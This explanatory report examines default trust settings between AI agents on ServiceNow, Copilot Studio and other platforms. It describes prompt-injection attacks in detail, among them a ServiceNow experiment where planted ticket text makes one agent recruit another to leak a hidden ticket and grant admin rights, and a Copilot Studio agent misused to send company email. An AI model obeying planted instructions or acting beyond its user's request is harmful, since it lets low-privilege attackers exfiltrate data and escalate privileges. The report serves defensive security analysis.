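# Default trust settings between AI agents on enterprise platforms

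## What a trust setting between agents decides

In business software, an AI agent is a language model set up with instructions, data and tools to carry out tasks, such as looking up an order or closing a support ticket. ServiceNow, Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google sell platforms on which a company can run many agents, and one agent can hand work to another. Whether this happens in a given company, and with what powers, depends on a few settings. Each has a default value, which applies when nobody has chosen one.

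A default can be open, allowing contact or action between agents until someone forbids it, or closed, requiring someone to permit it first. The switch for changing the setting can look the same in both cases, and a company that never opens the settings page gets whichever default the vendor chose.

### A ticket and two agents

Suppose an employee changes offices and files a ticket asking the help desk to correct the phone number in her personnel record. The help-desk agent that reads the ticket can sort tickets and answer questions, but it has no tool for changing personnel records. It passes the job to a records agent, which does have one. The records agent changes the number, and the help-desk agent reports back to the employee.

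In delegation, one agent hands a task to another, which then acts with its own tools. The orchestrator is the agent or platform component that splits a task and hands out the parts, and a worker agent is one that receives a part. Here the help-desk agent is the orchestrator and the records agent is the worker. On some platforms, a background component chooses the worker instead. An agent's maker is the employee who built it, who often has no administrator rights and may work in support or HR.

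In undated guidance for its agent-building product Copilot Studio, Microsoft recommends a separate agent when a subtask needs its own tools and knowledge, when many other agents could reuse it, or when it requires different access controls. Two agents therefore often exist because they should have different powers, and connecting them can undermine that separation. Microsoft warns in the same guidance that a parent agent that may not delete records can still get them deleted by calling an agent that may.

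### Five questions

ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, an undated documentation page, lists what a company should control when it deploys agents, including who can invoke an agent, what the agent can access once it runs, and how the platform logs its actions. That list works for one agent, but with two there are five questions: whether one agent can find the other, whether it has permission to use it, what the invoked agent can access, which of the two owners can read the log, and whether a person must approve.

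1. Can the agents find each other? This is discoverability. In some products an orchestrator searches, at the moment of need, among all the agents that carry a "discoverable" mark. In others a maker picks the worker agent from a list while building, and no search takes place later. An agent registry, a catalogue in which a company records its agents, can support either method. Much depends on the short text that describes each agent, because the orchestrator reads it when deciding where to send a task.

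2. Who may connect them? It could be an administrator, the maker of the calling agent or the maker of the called one. It could also be nobody in particular, where the platform joins agents automatically. The rules can give consent in a roundabout way. Under Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, an undated help page, a maker may connect to a published agent in the same environment if that agent accepts connections and the maker either owns it or has had it shared with them. An owner who shared an agent with a colleague for some other purpose has already met the last condition.

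3. Whose permissions apply? The execution identity is the account whose permissions count when an agent acts: the user's, the maker's or one that belongs to the agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, which the company updated in September 2025, gives the invoking user's identity as the default and a dedicated account as the alternative. A separate access list decides who may start an agent, and that list has no bearing on what the agent can do afterwards. In a chain of agents the platform checks each step against the identity of the step directly before it. It follows that a dedicated account with high privileges in the middle of a chain raises the standing of every request further down.

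4. Does a person approve the action? A supervised tool waits for someone's approval before it runs, and an autonomous tool does not. ServiceNow lets the builder choose this for each tool. Microsoft (2026), in a roadmap entry of September, describes a similar switch for Copilot Studio, also per tool and per agent. The call pauses and a message describes what the agent intends to do. The person can then approve, deny or approve for the whole session. The last option is convenient, and presumably it also lets through later calls that the person never looked at.

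5. Is the call logged where the called agent's owner will see it? Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, an undated post by a security company that sells monitoring for agents, reports a test of a Copilot Studio feature that Microsoft had unveiled in 2025. The calling agent's activity log showed the call. The called agent's log showed nothing, so its owner could have checked it every morning without learning that another agent was using it. Guidance from six national cyber agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends a single audit log for all interactions between agents.

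Agents from different vendors can also find each other and exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its abilities and how to reach it. The card is public, but connecting to the agent requires authentication (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The caller never sees the other agent's tools, memory or model.

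### How planted text travels

All five answers matter more because prompt injection can make agents do things their users didn't ask for. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. A recruiter's model reads the CV and approves it.

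Prompt injection works because a language model receives the maker's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one run of text, and predicts what comes next from the whole of it. Nothing inside the model enforces a border between instructions and information. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking the borders, training models to respect them and filtering out suspicious phrases. Programmers learned to eliminate a comparable weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix of that kind.

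An ordinary prompt injection can do only as much damage as the agent's own tools allow. A help-desk agent that can only read and sort tickets will, at worst, sort them badly or pass on something it has read. In second-order prompt injection, the injected text makes the agent that reads it recruit a more capable one, so the attack can also use the second agent's tools.

In an attack on the two agents from the example, someone with no special rights files a ticket with an instruction in its description. Later, an administrator asks the help-desk agent to sort the day's tickets. The agent reads the description and treats the instruction as part of its job. It has no tool for carrying out the instruction, so the attack would end here if the agent stood alone. But the attacker has also told it to look for an agent that can help. If the records agent is discoverable and a connection is allowed,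 the help-desk agent passes the task to it. The records agent receives what looks like an ordinary request from another agent, under the administrator's identity, and makes the change if its tool is autonomous. The security company AppOmni made this kind of attack work on ServiceNow's Now Assist, in an experiment covered in the section on that platform.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the second agent treats the request as sanctioned and complies because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness as implicit trust, where an agent accepts another agent's instruction or summary without checking the authority behind it.

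Conventional access checks do not catch this either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such case. A user lets an orchestrator summarise the invoices in an inbox, which is a read-only job. One message contains a demand for payment. The orchestrator passes the demand to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. The service receiving the call can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

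### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators wanted usage statistics on their compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

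The user could not have overwritten the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and it did so on the user's behalf. According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler held some authority from each of two parties and had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

Hardy also asked when the compiler's code had gone wrong. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the operators later added the permission to write in the directory. A default setting can cause the same problem in a records agent. Its maker builds it for three people in HR, and it is sound for that use. If the setting then lets the help-desk agent call it, the records agent is no longer sound, even though nobody has changed it.

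Tymshare first patched the system so that the compiler could specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would then have had no such capability to pass to the compiler.

David C passes on a similar rule for language models, from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A help-desk agent that had just read a junior employee's ticket could then do only what the junior employee could do. Agents usually run as the user, the maker or their own account, and none of these limits the agent to the privileges of the ticket's author, unless it runs as the user and the user wrote the ticket.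 Running agents as the user is the cautious choice for many purposes, but in the ticket attack the user is an administrator, so the agent would have an administrator's privileges.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler is limited because a compiler does the same thing every time and an engineer can repair it, while a language model's choices are probabilistic. The hostile request is also inside a document that the agent has good reason to read. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a fooled agent can reach.

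When agents trust each other, a company with many of them has to reconsider which ones deserve attention. Suppose one agent summarises emails from strangers and has no tools an attacker would want, while another pays invoices but never reads anything from outside the company. A reviewer who looked at each separately could reasonably approve both. If the first agent can call the second, instructions in a stranger's email can reach the agent that makes payments. An attack needs a way in and something worth reaching, and these can be in different agents, so the weakest agent that reads outside text matters as much as the strongest agent it can reach. The number of possible routes also grows much faster than the number of agents. If any agent can call any other, twenty agents have 380 possible pairings of caller and recipient, but an agent-by-agent review checks only the twenty agents.

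The attack may not be evident from the logs either. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool in the agent's workflow and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because the payments went out under a trusted identity.

### Which default, and whose

A platform often has several default trust settings, at different levels. The widest level is the tenant, which covers everything one customer has on the vendor's cloud. A tenant contains environments, which are separate areas with their own agents, data and rules. Below these are the individual agent and the individual tool. The starter templates and sample code that vendors give developers also contain defaults, but they are outside this hierarchy. A central administrator usually controls the tenant, an environment may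 have its own administrator, and the maker often controls the settings on agents and tools.

A tool and the environment it runs in can have opposite defaults. In a February security post, Microsoft (2026) reports that Copilot Studio tools use the credentials of the person talking to the agent by default, and that a maker who switches a tool to their own credentials gets a warning. Microsoft also mentions certain tools that use the maker's credentials by default. According to Microsoft's undated page on maker credentials, an environment allows both kinds by default, so makers may switch. An administrator can remove that choice for an environment or a group of environments, and the group's setting overrides the single environment's. But removing it breaks agents that run on a schedule, because no user is present to sign in.

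The February post also gives the example of a maker on a support team who builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a company database and decides that it needs no authentication because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says agents like this are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get any signal when one appears. This shows how much a company can leave to one person's judgement when it sets nothing at the levels above. It is a poor example of a bad default, because the maker had to move away from the recommended setting.

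Sample code needs separate treatment because its defaults reach only the developers who run it, not every customer who leaves a product's settings unchanged. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that a starter toolkit for Amazon's agent service automatically created roles with permissions across a customer's whole account, including permission to invoke any other agent in the account. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded that such roles "should never be used in a production system", and AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, an undated page, reserves broad deployment permissions for development and testing. It would be unfair to treat the toolkit's roles as the default for the whole service, but a role the toolkit has created keeps its permissions until someone narrows or replaces it, and an agent can move from a trial into daily use without anyone doing that.

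## ServiceNow Now Assist: agents grouped and discoverable on publication

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support, HR requests and similar work, mostly as tickets and other records in a database. Each customer has its own instance, a separate copy of the platform with its own data and settings. Now Assist is the platform's family of AI features. ServiceNow introduced the name Otto in May 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *ServiceNow unveils Otto & expands AI Control Tower*), and newer documentation uses it in place of Now Assist. Employees reach the AI agents through a channel, such as the Virtual Agent chatbot or a panel inside the product.

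Now Assist agents can call one another even if no workflow connects them. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, described how this works and how an attacker can exploit it.

### What lets one agent call another

By Costello's account, three conditions must hold before one agent can call another, and the default settings meet all of them.

The language model behind the agents has to support discovery. When Costello wrote, customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model, Now LLM, and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it. AppOmni calls Now LLM the default, whereas ServiceNow's reference page on agent settings lists Azure OpenAI as the default.

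The two agents also have to be in the same team. ServiceNow forms these teams by channel, so agents that a company deploys to the same chatbot go into one team automatically, often without users realising it. An agent that sorts tickets can therefore be teamed with one that edits records without anyone deciding that the two should work together.

Finally, the called agent must be marked "discoverable", which ServiceNow does when someone publishes it. A builder who publishes an agent for employees to use therefore also makes it available to other agents, which the builder may not have considered.

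ServiceNow also has a more closed arrangement. Its *Building AI Agents Guide*, an undated guide for developers, describes an "agentic workflow" in which several agents work together as a team, and only agents the developer individually lists are members. The automatic teams that Costello describes come from the chat channels, where the default is broad. According to ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, an undated reference for the same development kit, a new agent goes to both the panel and Virtual Agent unless the developer specifies otherwise.

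An administrator can shut agents out of Virtual Agent by changing a setting from its default, ROUTER_DECISION, to NEVER. ServiceNow describes the setting on its reference page as determining "AI agent discovery in Virtual Agent". With the setting at NEVER, the chatbot still answers questions but uses no agents. That would stop recruitment in this channel but also remove the feature the customer is paying for. Splitting the agents into separate teams is a more selective control.

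Once the conditions are met, two background components coordinate the agents. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information between agents and hands tasks to them. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. It can find only discoverable agents in the team that belongs to the channel where the conversation began. Together, the two components do what an orchestrator does on other platforms, but ServiceNow uses that name only for the one that searches. Costello remarks that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist.

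In a second article, from January 2026, AppOmni reconstructed part of the process from ServiceNow's code, some of which customers cannot inspect. The platform opens a plan for the job and adds the agent, along with its team if it has one. A planning component then splits the objective into subtasks, which the platform queues and runs in order. The person in the chat does not have to choose an agent or approve a connection at any of these steps.

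### Costello's experiment

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. The "Categorize ITSM incident" agent could read a support ticket and summarise it from its fields. The "Record Management" agent could read, create and update records, including support tickets, in any table derived from the platform's general task table.

He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The target was ticket INC0000001, which access rules hid from this user. Logged in as the user, Costello filed a new ticket, INC0000002, and planted instructions in its description for whichever agent read it to copy the hidden ticket's description into the new ticket, with help from other agents if necessary.

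The text had no effect until the administrator set an agent to work on the new ticket. The categorising agent then followed the text's instructions and recruited the record agent, which put the contents of INC0000001 into INC0000002. The ordinary user owned INC0000002 and could now read there what the access rules had kept hidden.

The agents ran with the administrator's privileges because Costello had left the execution identity at its default, the invoking user. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, keeps that default under the name "dynamic user". An agent called by a parent agent takes its identity from the parent, so the record agent also had the administrator's rights, and every access check on the way applied those rights correctly.

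In other tests, Costello planted more complex text and got an agent to assign the administrator role to the attacker's user. On an instance that could send email, he had the contents of records emailed out of the platform. The role assignment is the worst of these results because it gives the attacker lasting access rather than a single leak. The possible damage depends on the combined tools of the agents in the team.

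ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the attack and didn't stop it. Customers may not even have it turned on. ServiceNow's *AI Agent Studio overview*, updated in September 2026, describes AI Guardian, which handles suspected injection attempts, as a feature to enable on a settings page. The settings reference lists the Guardian check as off by default for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

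The restriction on who could use the agents also failed to stop the attack. The attacker had no right to start either agent but did not need it, because the administrator started them. Many of ServiceNow's later changes concern this kind of restriction.

Costello demonstrated that the attack can work but gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often a categorising agent would ignore such text. ServiceNow has since made GPT-5.4 the Orchestrator's default model for customers using Azure OpenAI, and a newer model may follow planted text less often. AppOmni also sells AgentGuard, a product for detecting attacks like this one, and the article advertises it. These caveats don't undermine the central finding about permissions. Once the model followed the text, no setting prevented an ordinary user from using an administrator's powers through a ticket.

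### Whether a person has to approve

Costello found that the attack works only when the record agent's tools are set to run autonomously. If they had been set to supervised mode, the administrator would have seen an unexpected change to a ticket and could have refused it. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions.

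ServiceNow's default seems to be closed. In the *AiAgent* reference, a tool's execution mode is either "copilot" or "autopilot", and a new tool starts as "copilot". These terms very likely mean "supervised" and "autonomous", though ServiceNow doesn't say so on that page. Agentic workflows also start as "copilot".

The same reference includes a complete sample agent that collects news articles. All of its tools are set to "autopilot", including the one that writes new records to the database. A developer who adapts the sample without changing those settings gets autonomous tools, even though the product's default is more cautious. This is fairly harmless for a news collector, but would be less so for an agent that edits personnel records.

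An administrator can also override the builders' choices. According to AppOmni, when the property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` is true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously. ServiceNow's settings reference describes the effect on the workflow, which then runs "fully autonomously" whatever the modes of its tools. Both sources give the default as false. If the property were changed to true, a builder who had set a tool to supervised might not notice, because the tool's settings would still show that choice while the platform ignored it.

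Even if tools are supervised by default, the ones Costello's attack used must have been autonomous for it to succeed. It is unclear whether ServiceNow shipped them that way or Costello changed them. In AppOmni's January research, the record agent's tool for creating records was supervised. Costello attributes the attack to "tool setup options" as well as channel defaults. The Hacker News reported the attack in November 2025 as an exploit of default configurations. The defaults do let the agents discover each other, but someone may still have to make a tool autonomous before the attack can do any harm.

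A company that bought agents to save labour has a good reason to let them run without supervision, because a supervised tool can't finish a job overnight or handle a thousand tickets without a person clicking through them. Costello advises keeping supervision for powerful tools, such as those that edit records or send email.

### ServiceNow's answer

AppOmni took these findings to ServiceNow, whose security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated the platform's documentation to explain it more clearly. Costello accepted that description but told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from default options.

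ServiceNow's answer is accurate as a description of what happened. The Orchestrator searched the correct team, the record agent had permission to edit tickets, and the administrator had permission to read both tickets. A customer could have prevented the leak by putting the two agents in separate teams or by supervising the record agent. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* also requires the person who completes the set-up to have the AI agent administrator role, and it is reasonable to expect such a person to read the manual.

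Even if the behaviour is intended, the default may not be a good one. ServiceNow assures customers that its agents work securely "within the boundaries you define", but ServiceNow sets the boundary of the automatic team, and the customer may not know which agents it includes.

The *Select channels* page covers the last step before an agent goes live. ServiceNow updated it on 23 November 2025, the same month as Costello's account. In this step, the builder chooses which chat assistants can invoke the agent, writes optional status messages and switches the agent on. The procedure doesn't mention that agents in the same assistant can recruit one another, or that activating an agent makes it available to them. An administrator could therefore follow every step correctly without learning about the setting that made the attack possible.

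ServiceNow's other statements make the default harder to defend. In a 2025 blog post, ServiceNow acknowledged that "even the best-designed AI agents need supervision" and described prompt injection as a growing threat. ServiceNow's *AI Agent Studio (legacy)*, updated in September 2026, makes testing and human oversight the customer's responsibility, especially in areas such as security and infrastructure, but customers can't oversee connections they don't know about. ServiceNow could have added one question at publication, asking whether other agents may use this one, and kept the feature for everyone who answered yes.

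Costello also overstated the risk when he told The Hacker News that organisations that don't closely examine their Now Assist configurations are "likely already at risk". That is too strong for a company whose agents only look things up, or one that has left its tools supervised. The risk is highest where senior staff use a channel that contains both an agent that reads text from people with few privileges and an agent with powerful autonomous tools. The number of ServiceNow customers that fit this description is unknown.

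### The Virtual Agent flaw

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a second problem with Now Assist. Unlike the discovery defaults, this was a software flaw, and ServiceNow had already patched it. It allowed someone with no account on an instance to impersonate any of its users, knowing only that user's email address.

The weakness was in the connection that lets outside agents talk to Virtual Agent. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret credential to every customer, so the credential did not identify a particular caller. The connection matched the caller to an account by email address, without requiring a second proof of identity. AppOmni used these flaws to impersonate an administrator, start the Record Management agent and create a new account with full administrator rights.

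MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October, according to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who host the software themselves have to install the update. The first safe versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of the agent application and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent interface. The public record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 January 2026, that lists no exploitation.

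The attacker in this case impersonated the administrator and addressed a powerful agent directly, without planted text or a second agent, so splitting agents into teams or making them undiscoverable would not have helped. A login default did play a part. AppOmni argues that requiring multi-factor authentication on the connection from the start would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. The patch fixed this vulnerability, but no patch is coming for the discovery defaults, since ServiceNow doesn't regard them as a fault.

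Even so, the January research shows that approval doesn't protect against an attacker who can answer as the administrator. The record agent's tool was supervised and asked for confirmation before creating the account, but the attacker, still posing as the administrator, gave it. Approval does protect against an agent that has been fooled by a stranger's text, because the real administrator receives the request and can notice that it is unexpected.

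AppOmni also found that the platform's internal routines could start an agent directly, even if it wasn't in a channel, as long as the agent was active and the user had permission. Removing an agent from a chat channel takes it off that channel's team, but a company has to deactivate the agent to make sure it can't be started.

ServiceNow's first response included removing the Record Management agent, which had copied the hidden ticket in the other experiment, from customers' instances. As a result, nobody can now repeat that experiment exactly with stock components on an up-to-date instance. The removal probably reduced exposure for customers who had never looked at the agent, but it does not affect agents that customers have built with similar tools.

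### What ServiceNow has changed

ServiceNow names its releases after places in alphabetical order, so Yokohama and Zurich came before Australia and Brazil. The dates on its pages can be older than their content. The *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for Zurich are dated July 2025, but ServiceNow has kept adding patches to them, and the settings reference is dated October 2025 although it already uses the name Otto.

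The Zurich notes list highlights for each patch up to Patch 10, and none changes the automatic teams or the discoverable mark. ServiceNow's *Virtual Agent release notes* still have a "Discoverable" list for the agents and other items in a chat assistant, and the settings reference still includes tables of teams and their members. The defaults Costello described are probably still in force, though this is inferred from the lack of any announced change.

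ServiceNow has done much more to control who may start an agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explained in a community post that from Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1, a builder can't save an agent without choosing who may discover and use it. The choices are people with particular roles, anyone who has logged in, or the public, and the default is particular roles. This setting controls discovery by people. It limits recruitment by other agents only indirectly, when those agents run as a person who lacks the necessary role.

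ServiceNow also changed the default for agents that have no access list of their own. It used to let users start these agents, but newly activated instances now block this. The Zurich notes date the change to Patch 10, while the access-control page associates it with the Australia release. Customers who upgrade an older instance keep the open default until an administrator opts in to the closed one, so that agents that predate access lists continue to work. ServiceNow recommends the closed default for everyone. Two companies on the same release can have opposite defaults, and the older customer, which has the open one, is also likely to have more agents that nobody has reviewed.

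Neither change would have stopped Costello, whose agents already accepted only the administrator, but both help when the person in the chat is junior. According to the access-control page, that person must satisfy the access list of every agent and tool assigned to a workflow, including ones the job won't use, or the run fails. The quickest way to repair a failing workflow is therefore to loosen an access list. Another way is to give the agent a dedicated account with higher privileges, which ServiceNow presents as a legitimate use of such accounts, but then an attacker no longer has to wait for an administrator to use the workflow.

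Role masking, introduced in Zurich Patch 4, comes closest to addressing the problem in the experiment. The builder specifies which of the user's roles an agent may use, and the agent runs without the others even when an administrator starts it. If the record agent had been limited to the roles of ordinary support staff, it could hardly have made anyone an administrator. It might still have copied the ticket, because an agent that edits tickets needs a role that can read and edit them.

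Whether masking applies by default is less certain. The development kit requires a list of permitted roles for any agent that runs as its user. But ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, from March 2026, says the feature depends on a separate instance-wide property. Unless that property is true, agents inherit all of the user's roles, which ServiceNow warns could lead to privilege escalation and accidental data exposure. A builder might fill in the list and assume it works when the feature is off.

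Companies can also supervise their agents from AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's console for managing AI across an organisation. It can require a designated "AI steward" to approve an agent before deployment, but AppOmni's January 2026 instructions include a step for the customer to switch this on. The console also identifies active agents that have gone unused for more than 90 days, which are worth finding because active agents could run outside any channel.

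Zurich Patch 7 removed a console chart of autonomous versus supervised tools, according to ServiceNow's *Changes to Zurich features and products*, updated in June 2026. It also added charts of agents departing from their goals and of suspected injections in agents' output, according to ServiceNow's *New features and products in Zurich*. The new charts could help administrators detect an attack like Costello's once it was under way. The removed chart showed them beforehand how many tools would run without approval, which is more useful for choosing settings.

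Patch 10 also added a "kill switch" that detects when the same record repeatedly triggers an agent. Its stated purpose is to prevent customers from using up their paid allowance. According to the release notes, it disables such agents automatically, but its default mode in the settings reference is "warn_only". An attack that needs only one ticket and one run would not activate it in either mode.

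A few changes have made the defaults more open. From Yokohama Patch 11, some agents and workflows are on by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist in Virtual Agent release notes*, so a channel may contain agents that nobody in the company chose to activate. According to the settings reference, agents share short-term memory within a conversation by default, and they also keep memories of past interactions for later use. If planted text got into either kind of memory, it might influence an agent that never read the original ticket. Costello's published tests didn't cover this.

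## Microsoft Copilot Studio and Agent 365: open within an environment, with separate controls for the whole organisation

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's low-code product for building agents. Makers work inside environments. Since 2025, they have been able to add one finished agent to another through a feature called Connected Agents. The agent that receives the user's request, which Microsoft calls the main agent, can hand parts of the work to the connected one.

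In Copilot Studio, unlike ServiceNow, the maker chooses which other agents the main agent can call, so planted text can't make it call an agent that no maker has connected. Planted text can still cause the main agent to misuse an existing connection, because that agent decides during the conversation when to call the others. The risk therefore depends heavily on who is allowed to connect agents.

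Makers have ordinary reasons to connect agents. Microsoft advises makers to consider splitting an agent once it has more than 30 to 40 tools, topics and other agents to choose from, because it may then choose less accurately. For a small project run by one team, Microsoft recommends child agents, which exist inside their parent and aren't meant for reuse. Connected agents are for work that several teams maintain separately, so the two agents will often have different owners.

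### Who may connect to an agent

By default, any agent can connect to another in the same environment, according to Microsoft's undated help page on the feature. To prevent this, an owner has to turn off the agent's "Let other agents connect to and use this one" switch. The owner must also have published the agent before others can connect to it, and the maker who wants to connect must own it or have shared access to it.

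The sharing condition makes the default much narrower. According to Microsoft's undated page on its security scan, a new agent starts out shared with no one. If a maker publishes an agent and changes nothing else, only that maker's own agents can connect to it, even though the connection setting is open. Sharing the agent removes this protection, and makers usually build agents to share them.

It is less clear which kind of sharing lets someone else connect to an agent. An owner can share an agent so that colleagues can chat with it, or so that they can edit it. Microsoft's help page doesn't distinguish the two, while Zenity Labs names "Editor" permission as the requirement. If only editors can connect, the open switch adds fairly little risk, because the owner has already trusted them with the agent itself. If permission to chat is enough, every maker in the environment can connect to an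 agent shared with the whole company. Sharing on that scale is the first item in Microsoft's February 2026 list of common Copilot Studio misconfigurations.

Connecting agents may also require owners to share them more widely. Microsoft warns that, depending on how a company has set up sign-in, a connected agent may not work until someone also shares it with the main agent's users. An owner who agrees to help with one colleague's project may therefore have to share the agent with everyone the project serves.

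An earlier version of the help page, still on Microsoft's Malay site, omits the sharing condition. Microsoft probably updated the page to match how the product already worked, rather than tightening the rule, because Zenity Labs had described the role of sharing in a post that the press was already covering in December 2025. An administrator who relied on the older page would have thought that every published agent in the environment was open to every maker.

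An agent's owner can't specify which other agents may call it. According to an undated Microsoft support note, an "allowlist" of permitted callers is available only for classic bots, the older generation of Copilot Studio agents. If an HR team wants its records agent to accept work only from the help-desk agent, it has to either leave the switch on and be careful about sharing, or turn it off and block the help-desk agent too.

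Once a connection exists, the maker of the main agent controls most of it. By default, Copilot Studio passes the conversation so far to the connected agent. If the maker clears the "Pass conversation history to this agent" box, the connected agent receives only the task. Clearing the box is worthwhile when the agents have different owners, because the conversation may include information unrelated to the task. It also prevents text planted in an earlier message from reaching the connected agent word for word. It offers weaker protection if an injection has already influenced the main agent, because that agent writes the task.

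The main agent's maker also controls the description used to determine when to call the connected agent. Copilot Studio copies this description when the maker connects the two agents, and later changes by the connected agent's owner don't carry over. If the HR team narrows its agent's description to "address changes only", main agents that were already connected keep using the old text until their makers update it.

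According to Microsoft, an agent with connected agents of its own can't serve as a connected agent for another main agent. This looks like a software restriction rather than a security measure, since Microsoft lists it alongside problems with citations and stray messages. Still, it keeps chains short and prevents networks in which every agent can eventually reach every other through intermediaries.

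All of this applies to agents built in the classic way. In the second half of 2026, Microsoft made a second foundation for agents generally available, first as the GitHub Copilot harness and then, by October, as the Microsoft Copilot harness. A harness is the software between the model and the agent that decides when to call the model and which tools to use. Connected agents are still in preview on the new harness, according to Microsoft's release post, *New and improved*. Microsoft's *Agents overview*, an undated introduction to the new building experience, lists connected agents as a main component but gives no default for who may connect. Makers can't move an agent from the old experience to the new one or back, so many companies will have both kinds for some time, and the defaults may differ between them.

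### Zenity's demonstration

Zenity Labs built a very common type of customer-support agent. It had some company knowledge and a tool for sending email, and could decide when to use either. The tool sent messages from the maker's mailbox, because customers expect an answer from the support address. The maker published the agent and left the connection switch on.

The researchers then posed as someone with access to the environment, such as a departing employee who wants to do damage. They built a second agent, added the support agent to it from the list and told it to send emails. The emails went out from the company's address. The support agent's activity tab stayed empty, and no page in Copilot Studio showed its owner which agents had connected to it.

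Zenity Labs adds that the attacker could publish the second agent to a chat that needs no sign-in. Anyone on the internet could then send email as the company, even though the support agent's owner had never made that agent public. Who can use a connected agent therefore depends on decisions its owner doesn't make.

The post overstates who could do this. It says that with the switch on, "ALL other agents" in the environment can invoke the agent. Under Microsoft's conditions, the attacker's agent can connect only if the attacker owns the support agent or has it shared with them, and the post itself mentions Editor permission a few paragraphs later. It leaves out this requirement when it describes a guest who gets into the tenant and can "suddenly" send official email, and again when it advises treating any agent with the feature on as open to the whole internet. That advice is a sensible habit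 for cautious makers, but it doesn't describe the product accurately.

If the attacker does need Editor permission, the connection is also less of an escalation than it looks. According to a roadmap entry that Microsoft updated in October 2026, an Editor in the newer harness can change, configure, share and publish an agent. Someone with similar rights over the support agent could rewrite its instructions. The connection makes the misuse harder for the owner to notice, because the support agent stays unchanged and the misuse happens in an agent the owner has never opened.

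Some news reports presented the demonstration as a real attack. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit Copilot Studio’s New Connected Agents Feature to Gain Backdoor Access* reported that attackers were "already exploiting" the feature, but then described what "threat actors" had done "in proof-of-concept demonstrations". dig.watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* carried a similar warning. Both reports rest on Zenity Labs' post, which names no victim and no attacker apart from its own researchers, so they are not evidence of real attacks, though some may have happened. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, correctly presented the work as a demonstration, but he too wrote that any other agent in the environment could gain access.

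### What owners and administrators can now see

Microsoft has added a good deal of logging since the demonstration, mostly for administrators. According to Microsoft's undated documentation page *Observability integration for Copilot Studio*, Copilot Studio agents now send records of their activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing all of an organisation's agents, without anyone having to install anything. Each time an agent is invoked, a record is made of the agent's identity, the user and the message. Each use of a tool is also recorded, with the data sent to it. Administrators can see the records in the Microsoft 365 admin center and in Microsoft's security and compliance products.

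In Zenity's scenario, then, the support agent's use of its email tool should now leave a record that a security team could find. It's less clear whether the record would show that another agent had prompted it. The records have a field for the type of execution, and its value is "HumanToAgent" in all of Microsoft's examples. The name suggests that calls between agents have their own value, but Microsoft gives no example of one.

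Microsoft also records only sessions in which the user has signed in, which excludes the anonymous public chat that made Zenity's scenario much worse. Agents that serve several tenants and agents with names longer than 42 characters are exempt too. Makers choose the names, so they could avoid recording by picking a long one.

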